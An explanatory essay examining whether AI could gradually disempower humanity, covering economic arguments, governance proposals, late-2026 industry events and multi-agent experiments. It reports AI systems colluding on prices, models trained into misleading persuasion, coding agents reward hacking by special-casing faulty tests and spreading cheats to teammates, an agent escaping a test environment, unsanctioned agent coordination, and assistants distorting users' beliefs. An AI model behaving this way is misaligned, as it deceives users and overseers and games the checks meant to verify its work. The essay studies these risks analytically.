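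Even the rich might not keep their share. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital that landowners didn't understand, and most of the growth went to newcomers. An owner can try to invest in everything, but even today nobody can buy a share of every startup.

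Millidge argues that unless people capture all the value AI produces, some of it will leak to AI systems, which will invest it and accumulate their own wealth. How fast this happens depends on the size of the leak, which acts like a lower return in Christiano's example. After 10,000-fold growth, people keep 91 percent of their original share if they lose 1 percent of their returns, but only 1 percent if they lose half. A small leak therefore poses little threat, but Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today.

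The comparison with aristocrats has an important gap, because the industrialists who displaced them were also human. Humanity as a whole loses its share only if the new wealth goes to AI systems that own property and use it for their own purposes. An AI system that starts a successful company on behalf of its owner makes that owner rich. Millidge accepts that companies have little direct economic reason to build AI that works for itself, and expects such AI to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in the freedom that owners give to AI. Mistakes and increasing freedom bring the argument back to alignment, as Christiano would presumably point out.

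Owners can also lose control without losing their shares. Investors know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with a small stake in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge expects this to get worse when AI runs the companies, so people might stop making the real decisions long before they lose legal ownership. He still thinks that during this period, which could last decades or centuries, most people could live far better than they do now.

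All of this assumes that governments continue to protect human property. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, describes a loss of leverage that would threaten owners as well as workers. Shares have value only while courts and police enforce the owner's claim, and a government that no longer needs its people could tax the shares heavily or take them.

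Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this. A democratic government could redistribute more generously than now, because it would no longer need to reward people for working hard. They also suggest that people who are no longer useful might keep political power by being able to cause destruction. They compare this to people going to the gym for the exercise they used to get at work.

A "Gradual Disempowerment" co-author argued in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay that the engineered diseases they mention as one way people might cause havoc mainly threaten other people. Such diseases would do little harm to a state that runs on machines, and that state would have a reason to treat a large, free population as a danger. The co-author also questioned whether people would go on wanting the same things if AI shaped their culture. The first objection is hard to answer, but it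 applies best to a state that has already automated its army and administration. Until then, people would still have votes, government jobs and most of the world's capital with which to protect their property.

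## Could people with honest AI advisers stop the process in time?

Votes, government jobs and capital protect people only if somebody uses them in time. Commenting in 2021 on Critch's post about multipolar failure, Carl Shulman argued that governments would act in time if their AI advisers were honest with them.

### A few governments and a warning

Shulman's argument depends on how few governments would have to act. By his figures, the United States produced over $20 trillion a year, or over $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan. China produced over $14 trillion, and the whole world more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. (The world total seems to allow for differences in local prices while the other figures don't, so the two blocs' share was probably larger than the 42 percent these numbers imply.)

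Powerful governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI systems were at least loyal enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, the systems would warn each leader that a war, or a country that left AI companies unregulated, could kill everyone, including the leader. They would also help each government detect and suppress any AI company that tried to overthrow it. A handful of powers could force the whole world to slow down, and they could give up a good deal and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman expected them to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, which leaders avoid because it would kill them, rather than as they have to climate change, where acting mostly benefits other people.

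Shulman allowed for one exception, which was that AI might let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the superpowers could prevent it.

The number of powers affects whether each will slow down on its own. Suppose a country gives up 1 unit of benefit by slowing down, and the added safety is worth 5 units, shared equally among all countries. With two countries, each gets 2.5 units from its own slowdown, so it will slow down even if the other doesn't. With a hundred, each gets only 0.05 units, so none will slow down without an agreement.

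Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures wouldn't race to the bottom in giving up control of their AI. Critch's own estimate in 2021 was at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would do this during the century, until humanity died out against its will. He gave a unipolar takeover of the world at most about a 3 percent chance. He said both figures had fallen significantly over about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting more pressure on technology companies. By October 2024 his estimates for both dangers were far higher. The 2021 and 2024 categories aren't quite the same, but he considered the multipolar danger larger in both years.

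Shulman gave no percentage, but he expected reasonably effective alignment of each system with its user to remove most of the danger. He conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

How much an honest warning achieves depends partly on the size of the risk. Suppose countries A and B can each race to build a dangerous AI or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 0.6. The winner of a race gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is some risk that everyone dies, which also counts as 0. The table shows A's average result.

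| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 0.6 | 0 |
| A races, with a 10% risk of extinction | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A races, with a 50% risk of extinction | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the risk is 10 percent, A does better by racing whatever B does. Both countries would prefer 0.6 each to 0.45 each, but they need an agreement that punishes cheating. If the risk is 50 percent, A prefers to slow down as long as it is confident that B will too, so the countries mainly need a way to reassure each other. A's preference changes when the risk reaches 40 percent. Honest advisers could help with both tasks, for instance by working out how the countries could inspect each other's data centers. But a warning alone isn't enough in either case, and a gradual process might look like a 10 percent risk for many years before it looks like a 50 percent one.

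### A war that honest advisers recommend

Another commenter tried to describe a catastrophe in which nobody lies and nobody knowingly takes a huge gamble. They modified Flash War, Critch's story in which automated deterrence ends in a fatal war. In the new version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI because they wrongly believe it makes them extremely well. The systems mostly try to do what their principals want, but they are bad at bargaining. They commit to retaliating immediately under certain conditions, tell their leaders about this, and convince them in good faith that this is the best strategy and won't lead to an existential catastrophe.

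Then something triggers the commitments. Neither side can tell how determined the other is, and the fighting is too fast for people to intervene effectively. The leaders may also think their best hope is to keep relying on the AI. The systems fight until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. If AI were powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without direction from human leaders, he would expect it to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. He thought bargaining problems could still lead to mutual destruction, but this usually shouldn't surprise the AI's principals, because it would have given them calibrated forecasts, in which events rated at 10 percent happen about one time in ten.

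The commenter was less sure that leaders would choose competent systems. Leaders might see that AI outperforms them in many fields and wrongly conclude that it is better at this one too. Competition could make them skip the tests that would show otherwise, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because earlier research on cooperation between AI systems had produced realistic simulations for testing them. Even if leaders could take back control during a war, they might not do so for fear of giving the enemy a decisive advantage.

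Shulman's reply is fairly convincing against the story as told, because the systems in the story are trusted with everything yet fail to foresee the most important thing. But calibrated forecasts give people only limited protection. If a system rates each of a hundred crises at a 1 percent risk of war, it is well calibrated if about one of them ends in war. Leaders who accept a 1 percent risk every time may end up in that war even though they were told the truth every time. They would also have trouble checking the forecasts that matter most, because a good record on elections or border skirmishes doesn't prove that a system can estimate the risk of a war that kills everyone.

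### Nuclear war or climate change

Someone else in the thread had drawn the same comparison with nuclear weapons and climate change. They thought it unrealistic to expect people to deploy very powerful AI after a series of ever worse accidents. That would be like the United States and the Soviet Union using nuclear weapons in every war where the weapons offered a temporary advantage, and destroying each other in the 1950s. On this view, the many near misses of the Cold War are oddly encouraging, because they suggest that something strongly pushed both sides away from the worst outcome.

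Suppose there were twenty near misses. If each had a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time was 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, compared with about 82 percent if each had a 1 percent chance. The absence of war therefore favors the lower figure by almost seven to one. This evidence is weaker if a nuclear war would have left nobody to study the near misses, though some people would probably have survived.

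But the Cold War shows only that states can avoid using a weapon. The superpowers still built tens of thousands of warheads while knowing what these could do. They also gave up little from day to day by not using them, whereas a country that halts automation gives up income every year. In the slow versions of the Production Web, companies make many profitable decisions, none of which resembles a missile launch, and each adds a little to the danger, much as each ton of coal burned adds a little to global warming.

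AI safety already suffers from a version of the climate problem. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Everyone benefits a little from such preparations, but a few organizations have to pay for them, so those organizations invest too little. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. Organizations would make commitments in advance, agree on shared procedures, set up permanent places to coordinate, and share their plans for responding to particular warning signs. This could be especially useful in the 50 percent case above, where each country would slow down if it trusted the other to do so.

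Honest AI could make the danger feel more like nuclear war by telling leaders which profitable steps were likely to kill them. This would deter them only if the steps did threaten them personally. In some versions of gradual disempowerment, a president or a billionaire stays rich, safe and powerful while everyone else loses influence. An honest adviser would have to tell such a leader so, and the leader might be happy to go ahead.

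### An adviser for everyone

Some critics of gradual disempowerment make an argument much like Shulman's. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the leaders of major powers and AI companies could lose control if truthful AI warned them. One possible answer draws on Kulveit's point that most AI works for organizations, which may not serve the people in them. A finance ministry's AI might correctly report that a tax on AI companies would drive away revenue, but unless asked, it has no particular reason to add that citizens will have no bargaining power in twenty years.

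In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes giving each person an AI agent that acts as a tireless personal advocate. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbor could reach a private deal that left both better off. Bargaining is usually hard because people have to find everyone affected, negotiate terms and enforce the result. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs, and Krier thinks AI agents could greatly reduce them.

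In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent asks a higher price for diesel fumes than other households do, and the truck's agent either pays or chooses another route. In another, a factory's operator wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a single price. Today those residents might never organize, because each has too little at stake to justify the effort.

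Others share Krier's expectation that bargaining will get much easier. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists, predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs, though it adds that much depends on how companies design the agents and make money from them. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia (2026) envisions agents faithfully negotiating and checking agreements on people's behalf. Forethought expects even near-term AI to help groups find deals that benefit everyone and hold each other to account. One of its readers replied that this understates the disruption that will follow when AI goes from helping people coordinate to doing it for them. That reply is close to the worry about disempowerment, since people who no longer negotiate for themselves may lose the ability to tell whether their agents are doing it well.

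Making negotiation easier also leaves people with a reason to bluff. Krier suggests that homeowners who face a developer could form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software turns these into a single offer. Krier argues that honesty is in each owner's interest, because exaggerating might make the deal fail and wouldn't raise the owner's payment. But whether exaggerating raises the payment depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. If each owner receives the highest of the three figures, the honest total is $90,000. The third owner could claim to need $45,000, and the deal would still go through at a total of $135,000.

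The developer could remove this temptation by naming the price first. But an offer of $25,000 each would then fail, even though everyone would have gained from a deal at $30,000. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their true valuation private, usually no voluntary bargaining rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The two sides in the modified Flash War have a similar problem, because each is unsure how much the other will risk, and faster talks don't help with that. AI agents might help if they could prove what their principals wanted, but a principal who gains by bluffing may not allow it.

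A reader of Krier's essay made the related point that some transaction costs are useful because they reveal what people really want. AI makes it easy to send out hundreds of customized résumés, so an employer learns less from receiving one. AI interviewers may improve the matching again, but the reader wasn't sure who would win this arms race.

Krier's proposal also depends on a state that protects people's rights. Someone has to decide whether the residents have a right to clean air, so that the factory must pay them whatever they ask before it can pollute, or the factory has a right to pollute, so that the residents must offer it more than polluting is worth to it. Paying the factory to stop would be hard for the residents in an economy that had far outgrown their income. Krier would leave such choices to existing law and democratic politics and would give poorer people free or subsidized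 agents. Those agents would represent them competently but could do little for people with nothing to offer and no legal rights.

Krier accepts that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because no outside authority can enforce a contract with the state. In the essay, public records of agents' deals make abuse more politically damaging, and automated audits catch corrupt officials. These measures could help while officials still answer to voters. But they would also automate more of the government, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken one of the reasons governments listen to people.

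Krier doesn't claim that the proposal can deal with every catastrophe. Nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen, and Krier thinks the state must forbid actions that threaten civilization. The proposal is therefore a better answer to the many small harms in an automated economy than to a race between superpowers, although Krier hopes similar methods might one day help with disputes between states.

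### What companies and governments did in late 2026

In autumn 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss limits in public. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab understood alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*).

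A joint slowdown requires a way to measure the speed of AI progress. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's results and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. But Cornelißen notes that OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

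Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement needs these parts most when each side gains by cheating.

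OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that sets out the proposal, also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But it argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is better evidence of restraint than a proposal, because the company gave something up. It also shows that a single company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, though not for how long.

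Altman and Brockman also warn that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Shulman would presumably reply that an aligned system could explain the danger to the leaders it serves. Those leaders would still have to decide whether to trust an explanation they couldn't check.

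Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three faults with perplexity as a limit. The first is that it reflects only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses later improvement through reinforcement learning (trial and error). In one of Kaplan's examples, reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

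Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by changing their training so that a model's perplexity looked worse while its abilities stayed the same. Or they might rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Kaplan would therefore also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

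Two days earlier, the independent researchers Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They consider a limit on perplexity good, but not as good as other ways to slow down. They point out that one could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would presumably be worse at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within the limit.

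This exchange took less than two weeks, and it shows that rival companies can share sensitive data and discuss a common problem in public. But neither company committed to a specific limit, and the argument over perplexity shows that it can be hard to find a rule that is difficult to evade, even if everyone wants one. The exchange was also between companies, whereas Shulman was counting on governments, which can force companies to comply.

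Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that this followed 13 years of discussion. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. Even if the experts finish on time, the process will have taken about 15 years.

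The talks don't show how leaders would respond to a trusted warning that they were about to die, so Shulman could fairly call them a different case. But they are relevant to the idea that having only a few great powers makes agreement easier. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A few powerful countries can impose a rule on everyone else, but any one of them can also keep the others from having an effective rule.

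## What experiments with many AI agents have found

Most of the debate about multipolar failure has relied on stories and economic models. Researchers can now also observe groups of AI agents in simulated markets or programming teams. The results bear on three claims: that AI systems can each serve their own principal and still fail together, that competition selects for harmful behavior, and that a behavior can spread whichever agent starts it. None of these experiments tests whether a society could lose control of its AI. The largest groups have 256 agents, which write code for a few rounds and have no land, votes or armies.

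### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond, Chan and 42 colleagues, including Kulveit, Kasirzadeh and Krier, distinguish three kinds of failure in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome better for all of them, much as when bargaining fails. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

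In one test of miscoordination, two language models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. They failed to clear the way in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model did what it was trained to do, so this is a small example of well-behaved systems failing together. The failure is easy to fix, since the models only need to agree on a side.

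Hammond and colleagues expect many problems of this kind to shrink as AI gets better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents could make worse. In one earlier experiment they describe, AI agents ran eight simulated countries. All five language models tested escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available. The result fits the worry behind Critch's flash wars, but the models are old, and a model playing a president in a game may behave differently from one advising a real president.

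### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing provides the clearest cases of AI systems that serve their principals and together harm somebody else. In 2017, many German gas stations began using software that adjusted prices in response to competitors, the weather and other data. Margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite.

Fish and colleagues later found a similar tendency in language models. Their AI sellers reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into a seller's reasoning and reran the experiment from that point, prices ended up significantly higher. This suggests that the sellers were avoiding price cuts partly because they expected retaliation.

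These early experiments mostly used identical sellers, but Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied them in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They prompted "patient" sellers to maximize profit over a long period and "myopic" sellers to maximize it over a short one. Each seller saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that determined how much customers would buy.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
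|---|---|
| Two myopic | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

If the competitive price is $10, two patient sellers charge about $12.20. The logic is the same as in the repeated game about human review, where two patient companies that could watch each other might both keep human review. But while the companies' restraint protected people, the sellers' restraint in not cutting prices means their customers pay more.

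Five sellers found it much harder than two to hold back from competing, which also fits the earlier arithmetic about automation in a crowded industry. So adding agents can make a group safer or more dangerous, depending on whether people want the agents to cooperate. Differences in model size did little to help customers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the smaller one followed the larger one's lead, and prices stayed 21 percent above the competitive level.

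How a company sets up its AI can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Each seller gains by undercutting the other until prices are close to cost, and most standard pricing algorithms eventually reach this competitive price. Language models that read an unsummarized record of both sellers' recent prices and set a new price every round kept prices high when they played against each other, but those that received only a summary and revised a range of possible prices every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price.

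The two setups differ in several ways at once, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. But Bichler and colleagues point out that a regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss the problem. This is fairly good evidence that testing single agents is not enough.

These experiments are much weaker evidence for the Production Web. The AI sellers do what their owners want and make them more money, at the expense of customers, whom the simulations represent only with a formula. The results support Critch's concern about harm to third parties, but they don't answer Christiano's question about why loyal AI would ruin the people it works for.

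### Sharing a limited resource

Experiments on shared resources address that question more directly, because every agent loses if the resource runs out. The best-known early test is GovSim, from 2024, in which groups of language models share a lake full of fish, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent does better in the short run by taking more. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource going only 54 percent of the time.

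Newer models have done better in a similar game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), agents take money from a pool, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a limit of $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone. Suppose five agents share a full pool. If each takes $12, they leave $60, which doubles to $120, so they can repeat this forever. If one takes $63 while the others take $12, only $9 remains and everyone loses the pool.

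When the agents had equal power, every model except OpenAI's o4-mini kept the pool going for all 12 rounds. That model was also the worst at working out how much it could safely take. This suggests that some of the failures in GovSim came from poor reasoning, which better models may avoid.

Good reasoning didn't protect the group when one agent had more power than the rest. Across six models, groups whose leader took more lost the pool sooner (the correlation between the leader's take and survival time was −0.93). Six models are a small sample, but the example with $63 shows the mechanism clearly. This failure differs from a robust agent-agnostic process, because replacing one greedy leader would have saved the pool. The result is better evidence that concentrated power is dangerous than that groups can fail with nobody in charge.

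Even among equals, better reasoning may not be enough to produce cooperation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably do so, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have lost nothing by it. The evidence on shared resources is therefore mixed, and the results depend a good deal on the rules of the game and the models playing it.

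### Training AI to win an audience

In all these games the agents' underlying models stay the same, whereas Hendrycks's argument about selection concerns what happens when developers keep the versions that win. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested something like this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. (The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay.) The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played an audience of 20 people, who compared two versions of each message and chose one.

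The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn what people had liked. Another language model checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of messages with each kind of harm before and after the training that included comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
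|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading sales claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a pitch for a watch case began to mention its soft silicone material, which was not in the product description. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation reported in the paper's summary is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of social media posts, while Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter.

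The link between winning and harm is also weaker than the summary suggests. The summary pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the gain was for Llama, while the rise was for Qwen after a different kind of training. Qwen barely improved at selling, winning 50.5 percent of contests against its untrained version, yet its misleading claims rose by about two-fifths. Some of the harm may therefore come from the training itself and not from anything that helped the model win.

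The experiment modestly supports the claim that competition selects for harm. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, but neither they nor the simulated customers received the product. A real buyer who discovers that the case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, so some of the lies that succeeded in the experiment may fail in a real market. Lies that nobody discovers are a greater concern, as in Christiano's story about machines that learn to make results look good.

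Both sides of the 2021 argument can cite this result as support. The trained models broke their instructions to be truthful, so Christiano could call them misaligned. Critch could reply that a company under pressure to win customers has a reason to train its models this way.

### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, could also spread between agents without any new training. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterward.

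Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of the tests. For example, a problem might ask for a program that adds numbers but include a test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, so correct code fails. An agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 5 when the inputs are 2 and 2, which the instructions expressly forbade. An honest agent would submit the correct code anyway or report the mistake.

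Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced most of this to the agents being told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents who were told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who received an empty record and were not told this.

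Catching a cheat didn't fully stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that other agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows them a method that works.

The reviewer in that experiment ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed and still caught nearly everything. Such a reviewer won't always do so well, and adding more copies of it may not help. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* argues that agreement between agents is weaker evidence that their work is right when the agents are copies of one another. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of cheats, all three will miss only 0.1 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if they always make the same mistakes, and adding more identical reviewers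 won't lower that figure.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

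The planted cheater can't explain all of the early cheating. Each network had 191 other agents, and at most six of them could see the planted agent's first cheat. Yet 11 percent of 191 is about 21 agents, so most of the early cheats seem to have had another cause. Seeing honest work fail may be one, because in a separate experiment 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates' code fail, compared with none of those with an empty record. The result may also depend heavily on the task, because none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second programming problem.

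The spread is agent-agnostic in Critch's sense only if it continues when the agents are changed. Cheating still spread when Vaid switched among several OpenAI models and two small open ones, though the rates varied. It didn't spread among copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they could see a cheat that had been accepted. But other researchers found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so using Claude models doesn't reliably prevent the spread. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents, including all those in the networks, ran on a single OpenAI model, so the study can't show whether a few honest models of another kind would have slowed the spread.

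The behavior also weakened when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively. There was little sign of a control loop that would restore the habit after people replaced the agents.

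Changing the rules helped too. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 when there were two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, which would change the mechanism rather than the agents.

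Outside such controlled experiments, Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research had found large-scale, unsanctioned coordination among OpenAI's agents.

### Measuring disempowerment in use

Experiments with agents that set prices or cheat at programming show little about how AI affects people's control over their own lives. The most direct measurement so far comes from *Who's in Charge?*, by two Anthropic researchers and two people who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in about a week of December 2025.

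Researchers looked for conversations with an AI assistant that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. In severe cases, the assistant confirmed a delusion about government persecution, or people relied on it to make decisions in many parts of their lives. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. That would be about 76,000 conversations a day out of a hundred million.

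About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The researchers found signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's beliefs in 0.048 percent of cases, or about 720 conversations, and signs that people had acted against their own values in another 0.018 percent, or about 270. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. These figures are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant.

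*Who's in Charge?* also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least a moderate risk became more common over the year, though the rise could have come from changes in who was giving ratings or from people getting used to confiding in AI. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average, so companies that train AI on such ratings may reward the behavior that puts people at risk. When the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

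These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. People also hear from friends, horoscopes and talk radio that their suspicions are right or that they should leave their partners, and the study didn't measure how often this happens. It also examined conversations one at a time, so it couldn't show whether anyone gradually stopped making decisions over several months.

A larger problem is that the study defines people as empowered in a situation if they understand it and act on their own values, which is different from having influence over society. A prisoner could meet this definition, as could somebody with no job, vote or property. The researchers chose it partly because they could apply it to a single conversation.

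Measuring influence over a whole society is harder. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that figures on how many people use AI don't separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who has AI write all the code may be freer to decide what to build. The essay suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

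Anecdotes have the same weakness. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", has started to collect warning signs, including Albania's appointment of Diella, an AI system previously used as a chatbot to help citizens with online services, as a government minister. Diella's title is weak evidence of who makes the decisions, and an obscure program that determines which benefit claims officials investigate might have more power.

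*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, proposes a more direct measure of power. Organizations would track how many humans belong to the coalitions that can decide an outcome. Suppose a board has nine seats and needs five votes to decide. If AI systems hold three seats, every majority still includes at least two people, but if they hold five, they can form a majority without any people. Counting seats would not detect people who simply vote as their AI advises, so the measure would need evidence about how members decide. Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to check whether they could return to human decision-making, which requires keeping people who still know how to do it.

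## Should safety researchers move from alignment to coordination?

Critch's posts of 2020 and 2021 were partly career advice. He thought nearly everyone worried about extinction was working on alignment and hardly anyone on multi/multi delegation, in which many people hand tasks to many AI systems. Christiano, Shulman and Shah thought this advice was wrong or at least overstated. Much of their disagreement with Critch was about what makes a company decide that an AI system is ready for release.

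### When companies release AI

In 2020 Critch argued that alignment research was useful mainly for what it taught the people who did it. He reasoned that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so better alignment research helps them release sooner and leaves governments less time to agree on AI treaties.

Christiano replied that companies probably weigh several qualities against each other. A company might, for example, release a system once its combined reliability and speed are high enough. If alignment research made the system more reliable, the company could release it while it was still fairly slow, and the systems in use would be safer.

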